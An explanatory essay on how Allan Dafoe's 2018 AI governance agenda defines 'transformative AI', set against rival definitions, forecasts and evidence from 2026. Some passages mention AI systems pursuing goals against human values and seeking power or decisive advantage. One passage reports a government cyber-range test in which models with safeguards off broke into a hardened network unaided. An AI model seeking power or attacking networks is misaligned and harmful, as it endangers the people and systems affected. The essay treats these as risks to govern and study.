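# Transformative AI in Allan Dafoe's "AI Governance: A Research Agenda" (2018)

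## What was the 2018 agenda, and how did it define transformative AI?

Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018) is a 53-page document on how the world could manage the arrival of artificial intelligence far more powerful than what existed at the time. Dafoe, a political scientist, directed the Center for the Governance of AI, a group of about a dozen people inside Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He wrote the agenda to map the open questions of a field that then had few researchers. Much of it concerns "transformative AI", which he defined as "advanced AI that could lead to radical changes in welfare, wealth, or power". Holden Karnofsky, writing for an American philanthropic funder, had defined the term in 2016 to mean a much larger change, and Dafoe deliberately set a lower threshold.

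### The document and its purpose

Dafoe had a first draft in July 2017 and released version 1.0 on 27 August 2018. He wrote most of the text himself, with colleagues contributing to several portions, and he singled out Karnofsky among the people he thanked. The Oxford centre's annual report for that year (GovAI, 2018) lists Karnofsky's organisation, the Open Philanthropy Project, among the centre's funders. So Dafoe knew the older definition well when he departed from it.

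In the preface, Dafoe restricts the subject to extreme risks from AI. He adds that this does not commit him to the view that extreme outcomes are probable, or even that they are the most important. He puts risks ahead of opportunities because people often need to anticipate them earlier, markets are less likely to deal with them, and many people weigh losses more heavily than gains. He puts extreme risks ahead of moderate ones because his audience of scholars, policymakers and philanthropists already gives priority to extreme stakes. Many of them are in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and careers do the most good.

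To show what such people should prepare for, Dafoe describes a hypothetical case set a year in the future. A leading AI laboratory concludes that a big 6-to-24-month push would probably give it superhuman abilities in strategic areas such as cyber-operations, persuasion, intelligence analysis or AI research itself. Nobody knows which abilities will come first, or how several modest ones might combine into something much larger. The AI governance problem, as he defines it, is to prepare for this situation and for the other high-stakes consequences of advanced AI.

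Dafoe sorts the research into three clusters. The technical landscape covers what AI can do, what inputs it needs, how fast it is improving and how hard it is to make safe. AI politics covers how firms, governments, publics and researchers will compete and cooperate over the technology. Ideal governance, which Dafoe considers the least developed cluster, covers what institutions people would build if they could cooperate well enough. He compares the whole to planning a new city, which requires knowing the price and strength of steel, understanding the quarrels between developers and residents, and drawing the master plan.

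The agenda separates AI governance from AI safety. Safety researchers study the technical question of how to build AI that does what people want, while governance researchers study the institutions and circumstances in which people build and use it. Dafoe says in a footnote that the two can serve as exclusive and exhaustive categories for the work of making AI beneficial. Governance would then include all of that work except engineering, from tax policy to arms control.

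Dafoe also defines three terms for AI systems by what they can do. "Advanced AI" loosely means systems substantially more capable and more dangerous than those of 2018, whether or not their abilities are general. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can reason broadly across domains. As he uses the term, AGI need not match an adult human, and narrow systems could be superhuman at many things without being AGI. Superintelligence is AI that is "vastly better than humans at all important tasks". "Transformative", by contrast, describes AI's possible effects on the world, and Dafoe leaves open whether transformative systems will come before or after general ones.

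### Where the term came from

The older definition came from a funder, the Open Philanthropy Project (now Coefficient Giving), which used it in 2016 to help decide whether to make AI a major priority. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) explained that he judged a cause partly by its most extreme possible impact. To get a sense of scale, he asked whether anything in the cause could compare with the most significant developments in history. He thought AI, unlike most causes, might compare with the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which in his view permanently changed the nature of civilisation.

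His rough definition follows directly from that question. Transformative AI is AI which "precipitates a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Since this left much to individual judgment, he added a more detailed definition, under which a development counts if it meets at least one of these conditions:

- AI systems could do, without human help, everything that human scientists do in developing some other technology, and that technology eventually wins wide credit as the main driver of a transition on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution.
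- AI systems could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 accounted for most of the world's full-time jobs, or for over 50% of total world wages, or both.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology with AI at its centre becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition.

Karnofsky thought that anything meeting the detailed definition would quite likely meet the rough one, though neither strictly implies the other. He called the detailed version "far from precise" and offered it partly so that a person could later judge whether transformative AI had arrived. The condition about jobs and wages suits that purpose best, because an observer could at least begin to check it with labour statistics and a list of tasks. The other two conditions again require a comparison with the great revolutions, which leaves much room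 for argument.

It was easy to underestimate how big a change he meant. Three years later his colleague Luke Muehlhauser reported that most people who encountered the rough definition misunderstood it, perhaps because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" was common and usually referred to something much smaller. To show the scale, Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the industrial revolution is far larger than any other on the chart, including those around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and both world wars.

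### Dafoe's definition, word by word

Dafoe leads into his own definition by arguing that nobody knows which capabilities will have the greatest effects, so researchers should consider a broad range of them. He gives two examples of how hard such advances can be to foresee. About ten years passed between Alexander Fleming's discovery of penicillin and the demonstration that convinced a major funder to invest in it. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers built their aeroplane, Wilbur told his brother that men would not fly for fifty years.

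The words "could lead to" define transformative AI by its potential. A system can qualify before anyone has deployed it, and it still qualifies if good policy then prevents the change. AI governance research almost has to define the term this way, because its purpose is to prepare for such changes before they happen. The phrase also covers indirect effects. Dafoe writes that small reductions in the cost of things AI already does could add up until they transform industries and world order. Governments might also come to believe that AI has great military potential, take control of its development and start racing one another. That belief alone could be enough to cause a radical break with the existing order.

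Only the word "radical" indicates scale in Dafoe's definition, and he attaches no figure to it. Critics have called definitions of this kind vague. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone find the comparison with past revolutions more specific, but also hard to apply. In a long footnote, Dafoe places his use of "transformative" on a scale. At the low end, people use the word for the mundane reorganisation of industries. At the high end, they use it as Karnofsky does, for effects that Dafoe calls "revolutionary impacts". Dafoe uses it for impacts of intermediate magnitude.

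Dafoe acknowledges that a wider concept may distract researchers from the impacts that matter most and dilute their efforts. But it also lets them learn from and contribute to the general conversation about AI's effects, most of which is not about revolutionary impacts. He still recommends the intermediate definition, in part because it also keeps researchers alert to achievements that seem small but turn out to have massive effects. He notes that neither the first domesticated plants nor the first steam engines would have looked revolutionary to most people.

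That is a good reason to watch for early signs, but a weaker reason for lowering the bar than Dafoe suggests. The steam engine did lead to a revolutionary impact. Someone who reserved the word "transformative" for impacts of that size could watch just as carefully for a similar technology, as long as the definition kept the words "could lead to". The difference is that the lower bar also covers changes that never grow into a second industrial revolution but are still grave enough to need governing.

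The "or" widens the definition again, because a radical change in any one of welfare, wealth and power is enough. The change can also be for the better. Dafoe's earlier wordings differed slightly on both points. The abstract of his January 2018 talk at Stanford, CISAC's *Governing the AI Revolution* (2018), refers to superhuman AI that would transform "wealth, power, and world order". In Wiblin and Harris's *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (2018), a podcast interview from May, he described transformative AI as AI that could "radically disrupt" the same three things. The August agenda replaced "disrupt" with the neutral "changes", dropped "world order" and added "welfare" at the start of the list, so a cure for a major disease would fit its wording much better than the May one.

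Dafoe does not sort his examples into welfare, wealth and power, but they fit these categories fairly easily. The welfare examples include large gains in health and well-being, as well as the loss of employment prospects and job security. He suggests that AI could displace enough workers to cause a political and economic crisis on the scale of the Great Depression, even if no single system did anything especially novel. This is about as close as he comes to saying how large a change in welfare must be to count as radical.

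Dafoe's main example under wealth is inequality. He argues that a digital product costs little to supply to one more customer, so the best product tends to take the whole market, and AI greatly extends the range of products that firms can digitise. Income also shifts from labour to capital, which increases inequality because ownership of capital is more unequal than the value of people's labour. Dafoe expects labour's share of income to become ever smaller if AI reaches human level.

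Power can be domestic or international, and the domestic example is repression. Dictators have historically needed officers and soldiers who were willing to act against the population, and the possibility that they would refuse has been one check on dictators. Autonomous weapons could remove that check. Profiling, ubiquitous surveillance and the mapping of social networks could also let a state find and break up groups that work against it. AI that made this possible would be transformative in Dafoe's sense even if average incomes and health hardly changed.

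Dafoe's list of what AI could change between states begins with the security of nuclear retaliation. He explained the danger in the interview with Wiblin and Harris. Submarines and mobile launchers protect a country's ability to strike back because an attacker cannot find them all. If AI could locate most of them from satellite images and undersea sensors, that protection would weaken, and very fast missiles would leave leaders less time to decide how to respond. In the agenda, Dafoe also argues that a large advantage for whoever strikes first could tempt a great power into a preventive war.

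In that interview Dafoe also said that extreme risks of all these kinds could come from the AI of 2017 with more data, sensors and computing power, even without better algorithms. If he was right, existing technology already "could lead to radical changes", and it falls outside the definition only because it is not "advanced", a word he ties to systems well beyond those of 2018. He might have counted the same algorithms with far more data as advanced, but he does not settle the point.

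### How the two definitions differ

Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI requires a larger change than Dafoe's. *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the 2016 Karnofsky post that Dafoe cites for the older definition, lists developments that could be very important while falling short of transformative AI, including self-driving vehicles, new kinds of surveillance, robots in warfare and policing, and automation with major economic effects. Much of this list also appears among Dafoe's examples of how AI could be transformative. The two mostly agree about which technologies to watch, since Karnofsky also counts surveillance and autonomous weapons if they drive a big enough transition. Karnofsky also expected to spend less effort on job losses and inequality, which he thought would probably develop gradually, do less extreme damage and be somewhat less neglected.

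The contrast between potential and realised effect is less clean than the wording suggests. Read literally, AI that "precipitates" a transition has already set it off, while Dafoe's transformative AI only has to be able to. Yet Karnofsky's condition about jobs and wages depends only on whether the systems could do the work at the right cost, not on whether anyone uses them. His condition about scientific research also depends on the credit a later technology eventually receives, which nobody could confirm at the time. Muehlhauser loosened the requirement further, explaining that his organisation did not necessarily expect the full impact within a few decades, only that developments in AI might by then have "locked in" that impact, much as the effects of the industrial revolution may have been essentially guaranteed by 1810 although most of them came later. Dafoe's requirement is still much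 weaker, because the change only has to be possible.

Only Karnofsky offers something close to a test for transformative AI, which is whether AI can do the tasks that accounted for over half of world wages in 2016. People could use evidence to debate whether AI had met that threshold. Dafoe gives examples and places transformative AI roughly between two extremes, but leaves the rest to judgment.

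The definitions differ partly because they served different purposes. A funder choosing among causes wants to find the highest stakes, and a demanding definition helps keep money from going to lesser problems. Dafoe was trying to recruit economists, political scientists and lawyers to a new subject. Many of them already worked on inequality or arms control and had no particular interest in a second industrial revolution, so a definition that included their problems gave them a reason to join.

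However, Dafoe did not keep to the middle of the scale himself. Just before giving his own definition, he quotes with approval Karnofsky's wording that AI this century is likely, barring an interruption, to be "sufficiently transformative" to bring about a transition of that size. In that wording, being transformative is a matter of degree, with revolutionary impacts at the upper end. On the first page of the introduction, he writes that AI could radically transform "welfare, wealth, or power", the three nouns of his definition, to an extent that could be "comparable to the nuclear revolution or even the industrial revolution". The nuclear comparison is more helpful for understanding him, because nuclear weapons profoundly changed relations between great powers, while nuclear energy, as he told Wiblin and Harris, was useful but not crucially so. His definition includes cases like this, where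 power changes radically without a matching change in wealth, which a comparison with the industrial revolution would tend to leave out.

The same sentence of the introduction includes a forecast of roughly 10% within a decade and 25% within two, but these figures are for a different event. They come from a survey that asked AI researchers when machines would be better than all humans at all tasks. Dafoe says so in a footnote and warns that the respondents are not known to be good forecasters. AI could radically change welfare, wealth or power long before it surpassed all humans at all tasks, so the survey figures are, if anything, too low for transformative AI in his sense.

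Dafoe used the term even more loosely in conversation. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Artificial Intelligence*, in the month the agenda was released, he said that his group often used "transformative AI" to indicate its focus on the highest-stakes challenges. He described developments that "will radically transform" wealth, power, safety, world order and other values. This version replaces the agenda's "could" with "will" and its "or" with "and", and leaves the list open-ended. In a later chapter for the *Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, Dafoe (2022) wrote of AI potentially transforming "welfare, wealth, and power" to an extent greater than the nuclear or industrial revolution. The chapter keeps his three nouns and places the change at the top of the scale he set out in 2018.

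## Is the definition precise enough to tell which AI counts?

On its own, Dafoe's definition leaves many cases open because there is no agreed threshold for a "radical" change. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) made this objection most directly in *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*, where they asked what would count as a radical change in welfare, wealth or power. They consider the definition circular. Someone who does not know how large a change must be to count as transformative learns little from hearing that it must be radical.

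Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone want to keep the term "transformative AI", since AI could have drastic effects on society without matching humans at everything. But they worry that people use it for changes of very different sizes, and that nobody can score a forecast without agreement on what counts as the event. They first tried to make the definition more precise in a 2019 paper, and developed it further in the revised version, *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

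### Irreversible change as the core

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone examine past technologies that people call transformative and settle on irreversibility as their common feature. Since 1945, for example, no great power has been able to plan a war as if nuclear weapons did not exist. In the revised paper, they require "practically irreversible" change, which seems to include changes that people could undo in principle but almost certainly never will.

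Irreversibility is not enough by itself, as their own example of the QWERTY keyboard shows. The layout dates from an 1878 patent and has dominated for nearly 140 years, although many people now think it a poor arrangement, because so much else came to depend on it. Yet it hardly changed the course of history. So Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also measure the size of a change. In 2019 they used three dimensions: how many areas of life it reaches, how basic those areas are, and how large and sudden it is. The revised version works with breadth and extremity, and distinguishes three levels:

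- **Narrowly transformative AI** could bring practically irreversible change to one important domain, as nuclear weapons did to war between great powers.
- **Transformative AI** could bring such change across most of society, as electricity did. Electricity is a general purpose technology, meaning one with many uses that enables further innovations.
- **Radically transformative AI** could bring change as broad and extreme as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The industrial revolution was extreme enough to show up as a break in long-run measures of human well-being.

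Dafoe's definition covers all three of Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's levels, because it requires a radical change in at least one of welfare, wealth and power, not in all of them. AI that upset nuclear deterrence and did little else would be transformative under his definition but only narrowly transformative under theirs. Their middle level is also called "transformative AI", but it is stricter than his definition.

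The reference cases are an improvement because two people arguing about whether a technology resembles electricity more than nuclear weapons are at least arguing about the same thing. The irreversibility condition is harder to accept as a reading of Dafoe. One of his examples is a political and economic crisis on the scale of the Great Depression, from which economies recovered. A similar crisis caused by AI would be a radical change in welfare even if it ended after ten years.

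Irreversibility is also hard to observe. The 2019 version applied to AI that "leads to" irreversible change, so a cautious observer might have had to wait decades before using the term. The revised version, like Dafoe's, requires only the potential for such change, so people can apply it early, but they then have to judge whether a change that hasn't happened yet would be irreversible. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone accept much of this, writing that people can only hypothesise about which systems belong at which level, since the levels depend on effects. For example, widespread surveillance was already technically possible with enough money, but they thought that whether it permanently strengthened authoritarian governments would depend more on politics than on technology.

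### Other places to put the threshold

Dafoe's own group soon returned to the comparison with the industrial revolution. Zhang and Dafoe's *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), a survey of 2,000 American adults published five months after the agenda, ends with a note about the Center that describes transformative AI as advanced AI whose long-run effects "may be as profound as the industrial revolution". This is close to Karnofsky's threshold, though "may" keeps Dafoe's emphasis on potential. The note plays no part in the survey's analysis, so it is weak evidence that Dafoe had changed his mind. But it shows that the Center was describing transformative AI in two ways at nearly the same time.

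This may help explain a mistake in *Transformative AI*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. The entry gives Karnofsky's definition and says in a footnote that the Center for the Governance of AI "reused" it in 2018. The 2018 agenda quotes Karnofsky's words only to describe what Dafoe calls "revolutionary impacts", and its own definition of transformative AI is different.

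Comparing AI's impact to the industrial revolution does not guarantee that readers will picture a change of the right size. Muehlhauser found this with Open Philanthropy's definition, though he was reporting his organisation's experience rather than a formal study. One reason is that "industrial revolution" can refer to several events. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone draw on a history by Robert Ayres, who counts five technological transformations since 1770. The first two, built on coal and steam, make up what most people call the industrial revolution. The third, built on steel, electricity and the internal combustion engine, roughly matches the "second" industrial revolution. Readers who think of the second will set the threshold for transformative AI about one level too low.

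Other researchers have tried to define transformative AI with a number. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) required AI to transform society by replacing humans in at least 50% of economically useful work, though they noted that there was no consensus on where the threshold should be. In the summer of 2018 they surveyed people at three AI conferences and received 164 complete responses. They asked what share of paid human tasks AI could feasibly perform, without using the term "transformative AI" in the questions.

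The median answer was 21.5% at the time of the survey, rising to 40% in five years and 60% in ten. The respondents' forecasts also depended heavily on the threshold. Their median estimate for an even chance that AI systems could collectively do 50% of human tasks was 10 years, compared with 25 years for 90% and 50 years for 99%. Anyone who wants a date for transformative AI therefore has to say which share of tasks they mean, because the concept doesn't specify one.

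The survey also shows how easily a threshold can change between definition and measurement. Gruetzemacher and colleagues defined transformative AI by the replacement of human workers, but asked about tasks that AI could feasibly do. Employers may leave a feasible task to people for years because of cost, law or habit. A share of tasks also differs from a share of wages, which Karnofsky's condition uses, because some tasks pay far more than others. A threshold based on work would also miss most of what Dafoe includes under power, since better surveillance or missile tracking could change politics or war while replacing almost no workers.

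Some economists count only the most capable AI as transformative. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), whose title uses a slang term for the probability of an AI catastrophe, reserves "transformative AI" for algorithms that let unaided machines do every economically valuable task better than humans. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) uses the same definition. Both add that such AI would fully automate human labour "if implemented", so they too define it by its potential effects. This definition suits models of economic growth, in which it matters a great deal whether human labour remains a bottleneck. Even so, *The Economics of p(doom)* says the exact definition "may be somewhat fuzzy".

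CFG's *Beyond the AI Hype*, a report from a European think tank, lists several of these criteria, along with a $100 billion profit threshold that it attributes to Microsoft. It then chooses a broader sense of transformative impact because the criteria are so unclear. Dafoe made roughly the same choice in 2018.

### The agenda's forecasts

The lack of a threshold matters most when someone estimates the probability of transformative AI. The agenda gives figures of about 10% within a decade and 25% within two, but Dafoe acknowledges that these are for AI that is better than all humans at all tasks. They come from a survey he helped run.

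Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, asked machine learning researchers in 2016 about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast of the 352 respondents, 21% of those contacted, was a 10% chance within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45. This event is far more demanding than radical change in Dafoe's sense, but neither definition requires AI to be adopted. Dafoe's requires only the potential for change, and the researchers were asked to "think feasibility, not adoption", according to the fuller results in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016).

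A smaller problem is that Dafoe attributes the numbers to the median respondent, but the medians AI Impacts published imply slower progress. When researchers were asked how many years it would take to reach a 10% chance, the median answer was 15. When they were asked for the probability by a fixed date, the median was 1% within 10 years and 10% within 20. Dafoe's figure for the first decade is much closer to the combined forecast of Grace and colleagues. That forecast averages all respondents, so a minority who expected rapid progress could raise it well above the median.

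The survey suggests that a direct question about transformative AI in Dafoe's sense would have produced even less reliable answers. Some respondents were asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Since occupations consist of tasks, this should happen no later than high-level machine intelligence, but the respondents put it far later, with a 50% chance only after 122 years. If answers to two such similar questions can differ by more than 70 years, answers to a question about "radical changes" would probably depend as much on how each expert read the word "radical" as on what they expected from AI.

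### Does the term need a threshold?

Forecasters need a precise definition, and so would a legislator who wanted legal duties to begin once AI became transformative. But Dafoe was writing for people who had to decide what to study, and he defended the broad definition by arguing that large changes can start small.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's reading of history gives this defence some support. They argue that merely transformative technologies came before both of the great revolutions, with domesticated plants preceding the agricultural one and steam power the industrial one. They think radically transformative AI is very unlikely to arrive without such a warning. They also ask why steam led to a larger change than electricity did, but offer no answer. If historians still find this hard to explain, an observer at the time could hardly have known which of the two deserved more attention,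 so it would have been sensible to study both.

The drawback is that almost any advance might be the small beginning of a transformative change. Dafoe admits that a broad concept can dilute researchers' efforts, but he does not rely on the definition alone to prevent this. He also tells researchers to prioritise questions that are important, tractable and neglected, and that suit their own skills and interests. These criteria remove much of the need for a precise threshold. A researcher can judge that nuclear stability matters more than the reorganisation of advertising without first deciding whether either is "transformative".

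The missing threshold is a serious fault in a forecast, though a fairly small one in a research agenda. Dafoe's agenda has a problem because it uses the concept of transformative AI for both purposes, and puts the forecast on the first page of the introduction.

### A test on the AI of late 2026

Current AI gives a way to see how much the wording matters. The evidence below covers each of Dafoe's three dimensions.

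The best evidence about power comes from cyber-operations, which Dafoe lists among the capabilities that could radically change the balance between states. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute tested two OpenAI models on a simulated company network that it had hardened, with no deliberately planted way in. Both models compromised the network without human help in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The conditions favoured the models, since their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. Still, if breaking into a hardened network costs a few hundred dollars, small groups could gain a capability that once required a skilled team.

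AI's abilities have risen sharply, but there is much less agreement about its effects on wealth. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) found that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. That is a large rise in 13 months, but remote freelance projects are only one part of the economy, so the figure does not measure AI's share of all work or wages.

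Studies of AI and employment from 2026 have mixed results. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In France, permanent hiring of young people fell more in exposed occupations, but *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, October 2026) found no discernible fall in total headcount. *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026) reported that Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and that youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. AI may well be making it harder for some young people to start a career, but that is some way from a radical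 change in wealth.

A Swedish randomised trial measured a benefit of AI to patients' welfare. Gommers and colleagues followed about 106,000 women and reported the results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (The Lancet, January 2026). Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and did not raise more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but this difference was not statistically significant. The trial is good evidence that AI can improve health care, but few people would call the improvement radical, and it is unclear whether a system that reads mammograms is "advanced" in Dafoe's sense.

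In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus (OpenAI, October 2026, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*). The proof is one of the year's major achievements in mathematics, and it is strong evidence that AI is far more capable than it was in 2018, and therefore "advanced". But it has not directly affected anyone's welfare, wealth or power, the three dimensions in Dafoe's definition. The proof might count as a milestone under a definition based on capabilities, but under Dafoe's it is at most a sign of what similar systems could do elsewhere.

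The verdict depends on which version of the definition one applies:

| | Could lead to radical change | Has led to radical change | Change on the scale of the industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power (cyber range) | Yes | Not shown by a simulation | No |
| Wealth (freelance projects, employment) | Probably | No, effects so far are mixed | No |
| Welfare (mammography) | Not on this evidence alone | No, the gain is real but modest | No |

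Because Dafoe requires only one kind of change, the result for power is enough to make the AI of late 2026 transformative by his definition. The test is easy to pass because "could" has no probability or time limit attached. Dafoe thought in 2018 that existing algorithms with more data and computing power might already pose extreme risks. The word "could" is at least as much of a problem as the vagueness of "radical", which Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone concentrate on, and their revised definition has the same weakness. Stating a probability and a period, such as a 10% chance within ten years, would make Dafoe's definition more usable than a precise measure of radical change would.

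Asking whether AI "has led to" radical change is a stricter test that people can check, but it gives its answer late. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that electricity produced no measurable productivity gains for decades after its introduction. An economist who applied the test during those decades would have concluded that electricity was not transformative. The lack of clear economy-wide effects from AI could mean that firms are slow to adopt it, or it could be the early part of a "productivity J-curve", in which gains appear only after firms have reorganised around a new technology.

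## How does transformative AI relate to AGI and superintelligence?

Superintelligence is one case of transformative AI in Dafoe's sense, but much weaker systems could qualify too. Dafoe writes that superintelligence would enable changes more profound than the agricultural or industrial revolution, so it would be enough to produce what he calls revolutionary impacts. AI well short of human level could still lead to catastrophe by contributing to a war between great powers or helping a totalitarian government stay in power.

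Dafoe names four sources of catastrophic risk: totalitarianism that is very hard to overthrow, great-power war, broadly superhuman AI whose goals conflict with human values, and "value erosion", in which competitors keep sacrificing what they care about to stay competitive. Only the third depends on AI being broadly superhuman.

### Why transformation could come before AGI

AI's abilities were extremely uneven in 2018. Dafoe notes that game-playing algorithms were vastly superhuman at some games and vastly subhuman at others. AI was near or above human level at recognising faces and translating, but it failed on Winograd schemas, which are short common-sense puzzles such as working out what "it" refers to in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big".

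If this unevenness persisted, AI could become superhuman at surveillance, hacking or persuasion while still lacking a child's ability to apply a lesson to a new kind of problem. Any of these superhuman abilities could shift power between states, or between a government and its citizens. Lower costs alone might also shift power, since a government that can already intercept its citizens' messages gains far more control once it can afford to have every message read. Dafoe had already said in a 2017 talk that intelligence is not a single dimension and that superhuman AI could arrive in some domains long before others.

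Dafoe also presents the opposite view, which he says many thinkers find plausible. On this view, most learning from a few examples may depend on one core faculty of general intelligence. A machine that had this faculty even at the level of a four-year-old could combine it with superhuman memory, speed and access to information. It would learn new domains quickly and could then speed up progress on almost every task.

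To decide between these views, Dafoe asks when AGI would matter for strategy. He thinks the concept is more relevant the more these three conditions hold:

1. The abilities that people group under "AGI" really do arrive as a bundle, probably because they all depend on general reasoning.
2. AGI has transformative effects, such as setting off rapid progress in many areas.
3. AGI arrives early in the sequence of transformative capabilities.

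Dafoe finds the second condition plausible but doubts the others. General reasoning might come in several varieties, with AI far above humans at some and still below them at others. AGI might also be much harder to build than AI that is superhuman at surveillance, hacking or even inventing in areas such as circuit design. In that case, narrower systems would already have transformed the world by the time AGI arrived.

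Dafoe weakens this argument in a footnote, where he suggests that narrow AI may be unable to solve a vast number of problems that have little data and close links to other domains. Strategy and persuasion seem to be such problems, yet he lists both among the areas that narrow AI might transform. His case for transformation before AGI is stronger for surveillance, where data are plentiful and the task is easier to define.

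### What if progress is sudden and broad?

The argument so far assumes that capabilities arrive one after another. Dafoe concedes that if most of them arrived "at the same explosive moment", much of his proposed research on the kinds of AI and their order would be unproductive. He therefore raises this question before the others in his technical section, and describes several ways in which rapid, general progress could happen:

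- Many tasks may depend on one common capability. Deep learning, for example, brought advances in image recognition, translation, speech recognition and game playing. Several powerful capabilities might also arrive close together because they help one another or depend on the same problem.
- A crucial input may suddenly become available, such as a large training dataset. A stock of computing power, data or undiscovered algorithms may also be waiting for the breakthrough that makes it useful, which Dafoe calls an "overhang".
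- AI may become good at AI research, so that each generation speeds up the development of the next.
- Investment in AI research may increase radically.
- Developing a system may cost far more than running it. A developer could then use the computers that trained one system to run thousands of copies.

Dafoe illustrates the role of inputs with the formula *f*(*X*, *Y*, *Z*) = min(*X*, *Y*, *Z*), in which the scarcest input limits progress. If *Y* and *Z* are 1 but *X* is 0, *X* is a bottleneck, and raising it to 1 immediately raises progress from 0 to 1. If only *Z* is 1, *Z* is an overhang, which has no effect until *X* and *Y* also rise.

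For an "intelligence explosion", Dafoe requires the feedback from AI research to have an "autoregressive parameter" that stays above 1. In the simplest version, each generation's gain is a fixed multiple of the previous one. With a multiple of 1.5, the gains are 1, 1.5, 2.25 and so on, growing without limit. With a multiple of 0.5, they shrink from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25 and their total never exceeds 2, so AI can help with AI research without causing an explosion.

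Dafoe cites arguments for rapid general progress from Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and arguments against its happening in one place from Robin Hanson, Paul Christiano, Katja Grace and others. He does not settle the question. The sceptics can point out that technological progress has usually been gradual, uneven and spread across many places. If AI follows this pattern, some transformative capabilities should arrive far ahead of others, so it makes sense to study their order.

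### What Dafoe took from Bostrom and what he added

Bostrom, the philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute, made superintelligence a subject of serious study with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Dafoe recommends the book as a rich overview and adopts several of its main ideas. One is that a highly intelligent system could pursue almost any goal, and would usually have reason to seek power and resources to achieve it. Another is "decisive strategic advantage", meaning an advantage large enough for complete world domination. Dafoe thinks such an advantage is more likely if new capabilities favour attackers and whoever moves first.

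He also treats the alignment problem, making AI pursue the goals its developers intend, as a serious risk. He reports that most AI researchers in the 2016 survey gave at least a 5% chance that superhuman AI would be extremely bad, for example by causing human extinction.

Earlier work on AI safety concentrated on accidents, in which a particular system does something its designers did not want. Dafoe's main addition is an account of "systemic" risks, which come from the way many actors compete and cooperate, and which he thinks researchers had relatively neglected. For example, AI could change the military balance faster than governments could develop new understandings, norms and institutions, making an inadvertent nuclear war more likely. This could happen even if every system worked as intended and nobody misused one.

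In his 2020 essay *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact*, Dafoe illustrates the term "structural risk" with the combustion engine, which contributed to urban sprawl, strategic bombing and climate change. It is hard to blame any one person or group for these harms. Someone could usually have prevented the damage from an accident or deliberate misuse shortly beforehand by being more careful or better motivated. With structural risk there may be no such person, so preventing the harm is more likely to require new rules or agreements.

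Dafoe differs from Bostrom in emphasis. Bostrom had also written about competition, and Dafoe cites a 2004 paper by Bostrom for the idea of value erosion. But Dafoe treats structural risk as a danger in its own right, whether or not anyone ever builds superintelligence.

Bostrom, Dafoe and their colleague Carrick Flynn take a much narrower view in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020). They accept that AI is a general purpose technology with transformative potential, but concentrate on superintelligence. They assume that it will arrive this century and do not try to show that this is likely. In their scenario, cheap machines can replace almost all human labour, early versions may quickly build better ones, and economic growth plausibly rises by several orders of magnitude.

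The paper then asks how these conditions should change policy for people with different values. Someone who gives economic equality an emphasis of *X* today should give it an emphasis of *f*<sub>*Y*</sub>(*X*) under the circumstances *Y* of superintelligence. People who disagree about *X* can still agree that the new circumstances should move everyone's emphasis in the same direction. The paper calls this a "vector field" approach because it gives directions of change from many starting points.

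Bostrom and colleagues assume superintelligence, so they can reach more specific conclusions than those in the agenda. For example, they suggest that it could be worth preferring a path that gives one actor a decisive strategic advantage, if that actor could use it to stabilise the world in an emergency. That advice would be dangerous if AI progressed gradually, because concentrated power may then be the main threat. Dafoe worked on their paper and the agenda during the same period, so he still took superintelligence seriously when he used the broader concept of transformative AI.

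### Three perspectives and three lenses

The 2020 essay distinguishes three ways of imagining advanced AI. One of them, the superintelligence perspective, focuses on an AI agent with cognitive abilities vastly superior to humans'. Dafoe thinks this perspective is most illuminating if progress is very fast. On this view, effort should go towards AI safety and towards ensuring that the few groups most likely to build such an agent have the expertise and organisational culture to do it well.

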